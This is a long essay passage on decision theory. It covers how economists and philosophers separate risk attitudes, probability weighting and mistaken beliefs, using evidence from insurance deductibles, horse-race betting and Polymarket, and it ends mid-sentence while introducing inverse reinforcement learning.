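An observer can't tell from a single choice between two deductibles whether a household dislikes risk because of how it values money or because of how it treats small chances. But these menus had at least three options, and the third can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a household has a 5 per cent chance of making a claim. It pays $200 for a policy with a $1,000 deductible and would pay up to $50 more to lower the deductible to $500. It may value every dollar equally and treat the 5 per cent chance as 10 per cent, since 0.10 × $500 is $50. Or it may use the true chance and have a curved utility function,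 on which a large loss is more than twice as bad as one half the size. In the first case it would pay another $25 to lower the deductible from $500 to $250, because this reduction is half as large. In the second it would pay only $18.61, because the first reduction already removed the worst part of the loss.

Households don't state the most they would pay, so Barseghyan and colleagues inferred it from how their choices varied with prices and risks. They estimated that households treated a 2 per cent chance of a claim as about 8 per cent, 5 per cent as 11 per cent, and 10 per cent as 16 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman's formula for losses also gives 11 per cent for a 5 per cent chance. Barseghyan and colleagues also estimated what an observer would conclude if he assumed that households maximise expected utility using the true chances. The table compares the most that a household would pay,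 under each model, to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500.

| Chance of a claim | Average saving | Expected utility with true chances | Curved utility and distorted chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | $34 | $57 |
| 5% | $25 | $75 | $75 |
| 10% | $50 | $131 | $104 |
| 12.5% | $62.50 | $154 | $114 |

At a 5 per cent risk the two models differ by only about 20 cents. But an observer who assumes that people maximise expected utility expects them to respond more strongly to changes in risk than they do, so he underestimates what households will pay at low risk and overestimates what they will pay at high risk. He would likewise have been right about the woman's ticket but wrong about her coin toss.

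He also ends up with a strange picture of what people want. To explain the deductibles, he has to make the utility curve bend about twenty times as sharply as it does in the model with distorted chances. Someone that averse to risk at every level of wealth would turn down an even chance of losing $54 or winning any sum, however large. The economist Matthew Rabin had warned in 2000 that expected utility theory leads to such absurdities when we use it to explain caution over modest sums. In the model with distorted chances, she would refuse every prize only if the possible loss were nearly $1,100 or more, which is still very cautious but less absurd.

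Barseghyan and colleagues could rule out some other explanations. One is that people judge a loss against what they expected and mind falling short of it. On that theory, a household acts as if a chance p were

p + k × p × (1 − p)

where k measures how much it minds. To turn 2 per cent into 8.3 per cent, their more exact estimate, k must be about 3.2. But the same household would then treat a 10 per cent chance as about 39 per cent, and the estimate is only 16. A theory based on disappointment fails in much the same way. Neither can explain the choices alone, though either might play some part.

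However, the study can't separate how households weight risks from mistaken beliefs about them. A household that knows its risk is 5 per cent and gives it a weight of 0.11 will choose the same deductible as one that thinks its risk is 11 per cent. Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the difference doesn't matter for predicting simple choices like these but matters a great deal to anyone who wants to educate households about their risks. Education would help people who have the risks wrong but might do nothing for people who know the risks and weight them heavily.

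The estimates also describe a population better than they describe one household. When the economists simulated choices with and without the random variation that their model allows, the choices matched only about half the time. Someone who chose a low deductible may just have made a mistake on the form.

### What the wrong explanation would cost

Even when an observer only wants to predict behaviour, his explanation of it matters when the available choices change. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical market where every household has a 5 per cent chance of losing $10,000. All the households would buy full insurance at $1,000, but none would at $2,000. A regulator considering a mandatory $2,500 deductible on every policy wants to know how many households would still buy insurance.

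A household that would pay at most $1,500 for full cover would pay about $1,340 for the policy with the deductible if it maximises expected utility and its aversion to risk doesn't depend on its wealth. If it instead treats the 5 per cent chance as 10 per cent, it would pay only about $1,220. The regulator who assumes expected utility must attribute all of the household's caution to the curvature of its utility function. A sharply curved function gives the most weight to the largest losses, which the new policy still covers. So if households are really distorting the chances, he will expect more of them to keep buying insurance than actually do.

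Barseghyan and colleagues point out that the observer could also misjudge how much the change helps or harms each household, even if he correctly predicted what they would buy. If the households' caution comes from false beliefs, he has to decide whether to measure their welfare by those beliefs or by the true odds, and he can't settle that from their demand for insurance.

Later work on deductibles has added another possibility, that people never look at most of the options. If someone takes a $500 deductible without noticing the $1,000 one, her choice is no evidence of how she would compare them. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) assumes that everyone maximises expected utility but may consider only some of the options. So an observer who finds that customers pay too much for cover can't be sure that they weigh risks oddly.

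Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, combine this idea with distorted probabilities. They model the car insurance choices of 7,736 households, assuming that each household either maximises expected utility or values every dollar equally but distorts probabilities. Either kind may overlook some combinations of deductibles. Almost no household chose a higher deductible for theft and storms than for collisions, whatever the prices. Standard models can't explain this unless households overlook some combinations. Barseghyan and Molinari acknowledge that their model still does not distinguish probability weighting from false beliefs.

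In *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, Starc, Ericson and colleagues (2016) show how to separate people's attitudes to risk from the risks they face using only their choices from menus. The method needs no record of their claims, and it does not assume that they know the true chances, which is a large assumption in the deductible studies. But for a policy against a single possible loss, the number such a method recovers could be either what a household believes its risk to be or how heavily it weighs a risk it has judged correctly. To tell which, an observer would have to ask the household or offer it something like the urn.

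### Bets on horses

Economists can also use betting to study long odds, because the results show how often bets at given odds win. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, used records of all 6.4 million starts by horses in American races from 1992 to 2001. Betting on every horse at 100/1 or longer would have lost about 61 per cent of the money staked, compared with 5.5 per cent for betting on the favourite in every race. Studies from the 1940s onwards had also found that bettors pay too much for outsiders.

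The prices of bets on a single horse to win can't show what causes this pattern, because Snowberg and Wolfers prove that either of two explanations can fit them perfectly. Bettors might know the true chances and have convex utility, like the woman who loves large prizes, or they might value every dollar equally but treat tiny chances as larger than they are. Convex utility need not reflect a love of money, since the pleasure of boasting about a 100/1 winner would have the same effect on prices.

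To distinguish between the explanations, they looked at bets on more than one horse. In an exacta, the bettor names the first two horses in order; in a quinella, the first two in either order; and in a trifecta, the first three in order. Each explanation, once fitted to the win bets, predicts what these other bets should cost.

Suppose one horse is at 4/1 and another at 9/1. At 4/1, a $1 bet returns $5 including the stake, so a claim to $1 costs 20 cents. At 9/1 it costs 10 cents. If the 4/1 horse wins, the 9/1 horse's share of the remaining 80 cents is 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or 0.125. Someone who thinks about the exacta in these two steps will pay 0.20 × 0.125, or 2.5 cents, for a claim to $1, at odds of 39/1. For the reverse order she will pay 0.10 × 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or about 2.2 cents, at odds of 44/1. The average odds in the data were 39/1 and 44/1.

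Someone with convex utility cares about how much she could win and how likely she is to win it, not about whether the bet involves one horse or two. She should therefore overpay as much for an exacta at 39/1 as for a single horse at 39/1. The two-step bettor instead considers a horse at 4/1 and then one at about 7/1, and bettors don't overpay much for horses at those odds.

| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, love of risk | Average error, misperceived odds | How often misperceived odds came closer |
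|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34% | 28% | 58% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39% | 36% | 54% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57% | 71% |

In a further test on 60,288 races, Snowberg and Wolfers used exacta and quinella prices to predict which of the top two finishers had won. The predictions tended to be right when they assumed that bettors misperceive the odds, and wrong when they assumed that bettors love risk.

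This is good evidence against explaining the bets by convex utility alone, but it doesn't establish that bettors "misperceived" the odds. Snowberg and Wolfers note that their formula covers both people who have the odds wrong and people who know them but weigh them unevenly. Like the study on deductibles, theirs doesn't distinguish between the two groups. Advice to learn the odds would save some bettors a lot of money, but others may already know them.

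The test also depends on bettors thinking in two steps. If they worked out the chance of the whole exacta first and then overweighted it, they would overpay for it exactly as risk-lovers would, and we couldn't use prices to tell the two explanations apart. Snowberg and Wolfers cite experiments in which people do fail to combine the steps, so their assumption is reasonable, but their conclusion relies heavily on it. And because they treat all bettors as if they were one person, their result can't show what any particular bettor was thinking. Some may like outsiders for the story they could tell.

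### Prices on a prediction market

A recent study of the online market Polymarket makes it harder to apply one explanation everywhere. People there trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens, such as a candidate winning an election. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines 588 million trades by about 2.5 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. Overall, purchases below 10 cents lost 19 per cent of the money spent, but so much of that money went on a few events that the margin of error includes zero. Weighting each contract equally gives a loss of 6 per cent, while weighting each event equally, however many contracts it has, gives a gain of 4 per cent. The usual pattern appeared in politics and cryptocurrency but not in sports.

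People who overweighted chances as the 1992 students did would pay 5.5 cents for a contract with a 1 per cent chance of paying $1. On Polymarket, contracts below 10 cents paid out at rates within about half a percentage point of those their prices implied. The errors were larger in the middle of the range, where contracts priced at around 35 cents paid out nearly 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those at around 60 cents about 7 points more often. Over most of the range, the errors were in the direction that misperception predicts, but they were smallest where psychologists would expect them to be largest.

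Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also looked for traders who love long shots. The tenth of accounts that had bought them most heavily in the past made 27 per cent of the following month's purchases below 10 cents, so some people do buy them repeatedly. They lost 22 per cent, and other buyers lost 20 per cent. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe say this does not support the view that a distinct group of risk-lovers sustains the losses. The similar losses seem weak evidence against love of risk itself, though, because someone who loves long shots pays the same market price as someone who buys one on a whim, and should do about as badly.

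Ignorance isn't an easy explanation either, since even the most experienced traders lost nearly 22 per cent on long shots. The sellers may know more than the buyers, or each price may reflect the few traders who are most optimistic about that contract. An observer who infers a typical trader's preferences from a price on such a market may be describing preferences that no trader has.

### The case for the simple assumption

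This doesn't show that an observer should always use the most complicated theory. If he lets both the woman's utility curve and her weighting vary, infinitely many combinations explain her $5.50. For example, a power of 0.88 and a weight of 0.078 fit as well as a power of 1 and a weight of 0.055. If he fixes the weights at the true odds, he at least gets a definite answer and a prediction that could turn out false.

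More choices would narrow the possibilities, but people's answers are noisy. An observer who gave the woman a separate weight for each of ten probabilities could match ten of her answers perfectly, including the ones she would have given differently the next day. He would then predict her eleventh answer badly. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, and the risk grows with the number of adjustable parts in a theory. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) uses a version of expected utility with one adjustable part, which sets how sharply the utility curve bends, and a version of prospect theory with four.

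The usual safeguard is to test a theory on answers it was not fitted to. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) does this for certainty equivalents by dividing the data into ten parts and predicting each part with theories fitted to the other nine. Expected utility with one adjustable number predicted people's answers better than assuming that they value a gamble at its average payout. Prospect theory predicted them better still, though well short of perfectly, so its extra adjustable numbers captured something real about how people choose.

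Prospect theory may not need all of its adjustable numbers. A theory can also fit the data well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) measures this flexibility for a version of prospect theory with three adjustable numbers. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) finds that a version with only two predicts certainty equivalents nearly as well as the full theory, while ruling out many more patterns of answers. Barseghyan and colleagues also guarded against too much flexibility in their 2013 study of deductibles. They tried polynomials of up to the twentieth degree to describe how people distort probabilities, scored each one with a penalty for complexity, and settled on a quadratic.

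An observer can keep the number of adjustable numbers small without choosing expected utility. The convex curve that explains the woman's ticket has one, the power of 1.59, and the 1992 weighting function for gains also has one. Barseghyan and Molinari gave each of their two kinds of household a single number so that neither theory would have an advantage from being more flexible. Simplicity is a reason to avoid estimating everything at once, but it doesn't determine which simple theory to start with.

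Expected utility predicts well in some cases. It predicted the right price for a lower deductible when the chance of a claim was about 5 per cent, and it fitted the prices of win bets at the racetrack as closely as its rival did. An insurer whose customers all face similar risks may not notice a problem until he starts selling to people at much lower risk or changes what the policy covers. The woman's friend has a problem sooner, because even if convex utility correctly predicts that she will buy another ticket next week, the friend still doesn't know whether telling her the odds would change her mind.

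## Can redescribing the outcomes make every choice rational?

Sometimes a person seems to break the axioms only because an observer has described her options badly. The philosopher John Broome gave the best-known example in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Filipović explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024) that Maurice sees choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured and not cowardly.

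Maurice's preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, so no set of utilities can fit them. Buchak points out that an interpreter therefore can't make sense of him, though we have just explained him in a few sentences, and that a judge has to call him irrational without considering his reasons.

The usual solution is to count "home" as two outcomes. From best to worst, Maurice then ranks:

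1. staying at home, having turned down Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home, having turned down mountaineering

The new description removes the circle in Maurice's preferences and also makes a prediction. If a friend offers him all three holidays at once, staying at home would mean turning down the mountains, so he should go to Rome. The old description gave no prediction, because each holiday was worse than one of the others.

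### Regret and hope

Broome's move also works on Allais's choices, in which many people take a sure $2,400 but gamble on a larger prize when neither option is certain. Suppose every dollar matters equally to a woman who chooses this way. Regret aside, the gamble in the first choice is worth 0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400, or $2,409, so she ought to prefer it to the sure money. But the gamble also carries a 1 per cent chance of winning nothing, and if that happens she will know that she turned down $2,400. If that regret is as bad for her as losing more than $900, a 1 per cent chance of it takes more than $9 off the gamble's value, and she should take the sure money. In the second choice she has no sure prize to turn down, so she would not have this regret if she won nothing.

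A friend could test this by having a trustee pay her winnings into a large pension fund, so that she never learns what she won. If she was avoiding regret, she should now take the gamble. If she still wants the sure $2,400, avoiding the feeling of regret can't be her reason, and she may be giving extra weight to certainty.

The woman who pays $5.50 for a 1 per cent chance of $100 may be buying a week of hope. If every dollar matters equally to her and she weighs the odds correctly, the chance of the prize is worth $1 and the hope must be worth the other $4.50. Her most likely outcome is then "losing after a week of hope", which is better than just losing. To test this, the shopkeeper could offer her the same ticket with an immediate draw. If hope explains the whole $4.50, she should pay no more than $1, but if she overweights small chances instead, she should still pay $5.50. If she offered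 $3, that would suggest that hope accounts for $2.50 of the original price and that something other than hope or the average payout accounts for $2.

In *Practical irrationality or epistemic irrationality?*, Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that people may reasonably enjoy the possibility of winning or value being rid of a risk, but he doubts that this explains every case. Some people who pay more to avoid an airline with a slightly worse safety record seem to believe that they might well die in a crash, so they aren't just paying for peace of mind. Schwarz thinks that even when they have heard the true odds, their mistake is in what they believe, not in how they act on it. If he is right about them, an interpreter who keeps adding feelings to the outcomes will attribute to them a desire they don't have and overlook a mistaken belief.

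### The cost of counting every difference

Filipović describes an investor called Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and wants only a high return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He has no information that would explain this. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we treat "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" as different outcomes, we remove the circle from Herb's preferences as easily as we did from Maurice's.

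We could redescribe anyone's outcomes this way. Every time a person chooses one thing, she turns down another. If we always count what she turned down as part of the outcome, no outcome appears in two different choices between pairs of options. Her choices then can't conflict, so she can't break the axioms, and expected utility theory would be useless as a norm.

Buchak gives two reasons why an interpreter shouldn't welcome redescribing outcomes until every choice counts as rational, even though doing so would prove that everyone maximises expected utility. The first is that the interpreter could no longer tell a mistake from a different aim. If Maurice means to stay at home but ticks "Rome" on the form by mistake, the interpreter can always say that Maurice wanted Rome on that particular form. Buchak allows that this may not worry someone who thinks that acting at all means maximising expected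 utility. Her second reason is harder to answer. If every outcome belongs to only one choice, we can't use what a person prefers in one situation to work out what she prefers in a slightly different one.

It also tells us very little about her beliefs. Pettigrew explains why in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). Suppose the $5.50 ticket has a value of 5.5 for the woman, and that "winning with this ticket" and "losing with this ticket" are outcomes that nothing else she can buy would give her. The interpreter can choose any probability of winning he likes and then find utilities to match it:

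0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 4.55 ≈ 5.5

On the first reading, she thinks she has an even chance of winning. On the second, she knows the odds and quite enjoys losing. None of her other choices involves either outcome, so none can be evidence against either reading. Buchak calls this problem *belief and desire proliferation*. Pettigrew agrees that it would trouble anyone who hopes to work out a person's beliefs and desires from her preferences, but he doesn't think it would be fatal to redescription.

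### Preferences that no choice could reveal

Once "home" is split in two, the axiom of completeness also requires Maurice either to prefer one way of staying at home to the other or to be indifferent between them. But nobody can ever offer him that choice, because if both options are ways of staying at home, he isn't turning down Rome in one and mountaineering in the other. Broome calls such preferences *non-practical*.

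Maurice's new ranking depends on preferences he can't act on. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, so by transitivity he must prefer staying at home, having turned down only Rome, to mountaineering. He can't act on this preference, because if mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means turning it down.

The American philosopher James Dreier thinks we can find out about these preferences through imagination. Maurice can set aside the cowardice and ask himself whether he would rather have a quiet day at home or a day on the mountain. If he would rather be at home, his preferences are consistent. If he would still rather be on the mountain, his preferences are circular even under the new description. Filipović notes that decision theorists already rely on something similar. Savage's theorem requires people to rank acts that would produce the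 same outcome whatever happened, such as one that would give them a dry picnic even in a downpour, though hardly anyone gets to choose such an act.

So whether anyone can break the axioms depends on who decides what these preferences are. If the interpreter can fill them in however he likes, he can always make the person consistent. If they belong to the person, she may turn out to be inconsistent, but the interpreter will have to ask her about them because he can't discover them from her choices.

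### Limits on redescription

Most philosophers accept that there must be some limit on which differences count. Buchak compares rules proposed by Broome, Dreier and Philip Pettit.

| | Two outcomes are different if and only if | What the interpreter must know |
|---|---|---|
| Broome | they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other | What it is rational to care about |
| Dreier | the person does prefer one to the other | Her non-practical preferences |
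| Pettit | they differ in a property that she desires or wants to avoid | What she likes and dislikes about things |

Broome used the example of Maurice to attack Hume's followers, who accept any consistent preferences. If a follower of Hume treats every difference between outcomes as making them distinct, consistency rules out no preferences. If she doesn't, Broome argues, she has to say that reason requires people to be indifferent between certain things, which limits what they may want.

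Broome's rule is hard to apply even to Maurice. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes the rule to treat Maurice's two ways of staying at home as a single outcome. According to Filipović, Broome would let Maurice separate them if it really is cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. To settle the matter, we would need to know which differences are worth caring about, which the rule doesn't specify. Filipović imagines a Maurice who would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to separate the outcomes, we need to explain why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat is not. If feeling silly isn't a good enough reason, Maurice may reasonably ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

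Dreier would let Maurice decide whether the outcomes differ. They do if he cares that staying at home means refusing the mountains. If he had never noticed the circle in his preferences, or had noticed it and didn't care what he was turning down, he would be irrational. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, whose preferences form the same circle for different reasons. She loves skiing more than being at home, and Rome more than skiing, but she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. If she is asked to compare mountaineering with a day at home after turning down Rome, she will choose mountaineering, so she fails the test that Maurice passed. Yet her preferences seem as reasonable as his. This is a good objection to testing everyone with the same comparison, but not to Dreier's rule, because Mauricette does care whether she is visiting Rome instead of skiing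 or instead of staying at home. Mamou allows that Dreier could test all such comparisons, but thinks it implausible that people must make so many to count as rational.

Pettit's rule works well for a case that Mamou takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest prefers a big apple to an orange, and an orange to a small apple. But when the bowl contains only the two apples, she takes the small one, because her host will eat whatever she leaves. She wants to avoid being greedy, and being greedy is a property that many other choices share, so we can expect her to take the smaller slice of cake as well. An interpreter who looks for such properties can use one choice to predict others, much as Thoma's flatmate can use a liking for coffee to explain what someone does on many different mornings.

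Filipović argues that rules like Dreier's and Pettit's, which depend on what the person cares about, are too permissive. People use the same interests to judge what counts as an outcome and to rank the outcomes, so their rankings will nearly always be consistent. Herb cares whether he is turning down Volkswagen, and if someone objects that this isn't a real property of the shares, he can say that he dislikes owning Italian shares when German ones are available. But Pettit's rule would at least let us check his story, since the same dislike should show when he buys a car or a coffee machine.

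Only Broome's rule makes a standard of rationality part of interpretation. Buchak compares it to a principle of charity, because an interpreter who uses it can credit a person with drawing a distinction only if it is rational to draw it. The rule can therefore hide what a person wants. Suppose a woman refuses lottery ticket number 13 and pays $1 extra for number 14, which has the same chance of the same prize. If it isn't rational to care about the number, an interpreter who follows Broome's rule must treat winning with either ticket as one outcome and losing with either as another. He can then say only that she paid a dollar for nothing. Anyone who doesn't follow the rule can see that she is superstitious. A friend might tell her that it is silly to fear a number, but the friend must first recognize that she fears it.

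An advantage of Broome's rule is that an interpreter can apply it without knowing much about the person, whereas Dreier's and Pettit's, as Buchak points out, require him to know something about her mind first. Under the principle of humanity, the interpreter can also ask whether a human being might care about the difference, rationally or not. Most of us have been afraid of looking cowardly, and some of us avoid the number 13, but it is hard to imagine hating Fiat only in the presence of Volkswagen. If Herb insists that he does, he may be telling the truth, but we would need to hear more to understand him.

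Mamou thinks that decision theorists needn't settle on a rule. They assume that a description already includes everything that matters to the person, and leave it to a separate theory to determine when a description is good. Filipović replies that this would still excuse Herb's preferences, since the alternatives matter to him. He suggests that we stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity isn't always required. A judge could then excuse Maurice but not Herb. Giving up transitivity would be a bigger problem for an interpreter, who can't use Ramsey's method to measure the desires of someone who prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to home.

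### Pettigrew and Buchak on risk

Pettigrew uses redescription to defend expected utility theory against Buchak, whose own theory allows a person to give worse outcomes more weight than their probability. He argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015) that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that hers can. Buchak illustrates his method with Rhoda, her cautious gambler, who gives a chance p of doing better a weight of p². Rhoda considers a gamble with three possible outcomes:

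| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Utility if she gets it for certain | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Weight in Buchak's theory | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Weight divided by chance | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Utility if she gets it from this gamble | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

In Buchak's theory, we multiply the weights by the utilities in the second row and get 4.14. Pettigrew keeps the true chances and changes the utilities instead, as in the last row. The expected utility is 0.3 × 5.1 + 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 2.4, which is also 4.14. He treats each outcome as a pair, made up of what Rhoda gets and the gamble she got it from. He thinks this makes psychological sense, because a cautious person cares how sure she was of getting what she got. If Rhoda gets the best outcome, she knows she was lucky. If she gets the worst, she was certain to do at least that well and might have done better.

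This avoids the problem of the lottery ticket, because Pettigrew can't choose the new utilities freely. Each depends on how much Rhoda would value the same thing for certain and on her attitude to risk, so her preferences still determine a single probability function. Buchak had doubted that any redescription could do this consistently. Suppose we split the middle outcome into two, with chances of 0.2 and 0.1 and the same utility of 5. If we rank the likelier one lower, we multiply their utilities by 1.2 and 0.9, but if we rank it higher, we multiply them by 1.0 and 1.3. Pettigrew treats outcomes of equal utility as one, which gives 1.1 for both, and Buchak accepts that this solves the problem.

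She had also objected that decision theory is about taking means to ends, so only ends should have utilities, and Pettigrew's pairs mix ends with means. He replies that people often care how an outcome comes about. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, he says that someone may reasonably think it worse to kill a person herself than for someone else to do it. This is a good answer for deaths, but it doesn't show that Rhoda cares how she comes to have money.

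Buchak's main reply is that the new utilities don't tell us what Rhoda wants. In the table, the best outcome is worth less to her than the worst. That might only mean that she minds how she gets things. But the zero on a utility scale is arbitrary, so we should be able to subtract the same amount from all of her original utilities without changing anything real. If we do this and then apply Pettigrew's method, we get:

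| Utilities for certain | Worst, from the gamble | Middle, from the gamble | Best, from the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

All three rows represent the same preferences between gambles, yet the best outcome ranks last in the first row, second in the second and first in the third. If Rhoda does rank these outcomes, we can't learn her ranking from Pettigrew's numbers. They don't support his psychological explanation either. He says that a cautious person values the worst outcome more when it comes from a gamble, but in the third row she values it less, because multiplying −2 by 1.7 gives −3.4. Buchak concludes that he has combined how much Rhoda wants something and how she feels about risk into a number that measures neither.

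This matters less to someone who is only judging Rhoda's preferences, since Pettigrew and Buchak allow the same ones. But Buchak argues in another paper that we can't tell whether regularly violating expected utility theory is rational until we know what people are doing when they violate it. Suppose Rhoda turns down a bet on a coin. On Pettigrew's description, she wants money less if she has to win it by luck. On Buchak's, she wants it just as much but cares more about what happens if she loses. Both descriptions predict the same choices between gambles, so those choices can't show which is right. But a friend could wait until Rhoda wins something and see whether she is less pleased with it than she would be with a present.

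## Can choices alone separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

A woman at a meeting is offered a cheese sandwich and a ham sandwich, and she takes the cheese. She may have wanted the cheese and chosen well. She may have wanted the ham and chosen perversely, by taking whichever sandwich she wanted less. Or she may not care what she eats and take cheese from habit. All three explanations fit her choice. They would still fit if she took the cheese at every meeting for a year, because someone who chooses perversely or from habit can be as consistent as someone who chooses well.

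Most of us would dismiss the second explanation at once. But her choices don't rule it out, so we must be relying on something else.

### People who obey the axioms

The problem remains even if we rule out bad choices by studying only people who obey the axioms of expected utility theory. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda described a person whose preferences satisfy every axiom, so a theorist can represent her as maximising expected utility with ordinary probabilities. But her real degrees of belief run from 1, for what she thinks impossible, to 10, for what she thinks certain. Where the theorist's probability is p, her degree of belief is 9p + 1.

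If the theorist says she thinks rain is 30 per cent likely, her degree of belief is 3.7 in rain and 7.3 in no rain. These add up to 11, although she is certain that one or the other will happen, and her degree of belief in a certainty is only 10. So her beliefs are not probabilities. She makes up for this by using a different decision rule, such as subtracting 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying it by a utility. A gamble worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't then scores 2.7 × 10 + 6.3 × 0 = 27, and a guaranteed 3 scores 2.7 × 3 + 6.3 × 3 = 27. She is indifferent between them, as the theorist predicts.

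With Zynda's numbers, she could fairly be described as only using different units, like someone who measures temperature in Fahrenheit. But we can make the difference larger. Suppose another woman feels only 9 per cent sure that it will rain and 49 per cent sure that it won't, and takes the square root of each figure before multiplying. She also acts as if rain were 30 per cent likely, but rain would surprise her much more than it would surprise someone who really thought it was 30 per cent likely.

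Meacham and Weisberg, who criticised the use of ideal counterparts, also argued that decision theory can't rest on representation theorems, because how we can represent a person may differ from what she really believes and wants. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson summarise this argument in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, and Thoma points out the same gap. The theorems also can't show that anyone ought to have beliefs that obey the laws of probability. Even a proof that everyone ought to obey the axioms wouldn't show this, because Zynda's woman already obeys them without having such beliefs.

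Some philosophers avoid this gap by saying that having certain beliefs and desires is nothing more than having preferences that fit them. On this view, an interpreter who uses a representation theorem can't get someone's beliefs and desires wrong. But the view also implies that the woman who feels 9 per cent sure of rain couldn't exist, and it seems that she could.

### More choices and more evidence

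David Lewis argued in 1983 that we could know everything a man does and everything he sees, hears and feels, and still not know what he believes and wants. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, defends the argument and puts it in numerical terms. Elliott assumes that the man, Karl, always maximises expected utility, learns correctly from his evidence, and never changes his basic values.

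Suppose Karl leaves money in his will to plant a wood. He will be dead before the trees grow, so nothing he does or senses depends on whether the wood stays small, grows to a medium size or flourishes. Here are three interpretations of him, using Elliott's numbers. Each cell gives the chance Karl assigns to an outcome and the value he puts on it.

| | Small wood | Middling wood | Flourishing wood | Average value |
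|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1/6, worth 3 | 1/3, worth 6 | 1/2, worth 9 | 7 |
| Second reading | 1/2, worth 7 | 1/2, worth 7 | 0, worth 5 | 7 |
| Third reading | 1/2, worth 9 | 1/3, worth 6 | 1/6, worth 3 | 7 |

On the first reading, Karl expects the wood to do well and hopes it will. On the second, he is sure it won't and would be sorry if it did. On the third, he expects a small wood and wants one. Leaving the money is worth 7 to him on every reading, so he makes the same will. If a forester sends him a report while he is alive, the report is part of his evidence, and we can adjust the strange readings so that he responds to it exactly as he does on the first. The readings need to differ only about what happens after he has received all his evidence.

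Ramsey's and Savage's theorems seem to show that choices can fix a person's beliefs and desires, but they start from a complete ranking of options, including many that nobody has offered the person. To discover this ranking from the choices of someone like Karl, we have to ask what he would choose if he had only two options. Elliott thinks that this method fails unless removing the other options changes Karl's situation only slightly. At dinner time Karl can go out for Thai food or Italian, but he could also sing a Springsteen ballad or dance around like a chicken. To find out which of the last two he prefers, we would have to take away all his other options. If he didn't notice, he would have no reason to behave differently. If he did notice, he would think his situation was very strange, and his choice would tell us little about what he prefers now.

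This objection is weaker against Ramsey's own experiments, because offering someone a choice between $40 and the toss of a coin hardly changes her view of the world. But an experimenter can't offer Karl a choice between two futures for his wood, so the method can measure only a small part of what he cares about.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make a more general objection, in reply to philosophers who think the physical facts about a person settle what she believes, wants and means. These philosophers defend their view by describing an interpreter who starts with only those facts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that if the interpreter relies on any existing decision theory, either he will be left with several readings of her, or his method won't apply to ordinary people, or he will need information he can't get.

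In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which impressed both Lewis and Davidson, even complete preferences don't determine unique beliefs and desires. Savage's theory does better, but many people violate its axioms when they face Allais's choices. Ramsey's theorist has to describe gambles to the person in words, so, as Davidson recognised, he can't begin until he knows what the person's words mean.

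A follower of Lewis could use Elliott's paper to answer Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, though it isn't a reply to them. On Elliott's account, Lewis did not need the representation theorems, because he used the principles of humanity, his limits on what people can believe and want, to choose between readings that fit equally well. Lewis could therefore accept that choices leave several readings open. It wouldn't matter if Karl broke the axioms, because Lewis expected people to be only roughly rational. The interpreter would need to know only what Karl senses and how he moves, though Elliott admits that describing someone's evidence in purely physical terms will take more work.

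This answer relies heavily on the principles of humanity, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that such principles give a single result. Three interpreters with different beliefs and desires may all read a person charitably and still disagree about her. Their disagreement is a serious problem if the physical facts are supposed to settle what she thinks, but it matters less to a friend who wants to know whether Karl cares about trees, because very few people would pay for a wood and hope that it did badly.

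### Planners and rewards

Computer scientists face the same problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the use of programs to infer what someone wants from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. Her *reward function*, R, gives a number between −1 and 1 for how much she wants to take each action in each situation. Her *planner*, p, is whatever turns these rewards into behaviour, including all her biases, habits and mistakes. Together they produce her *policy*, π, which is a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

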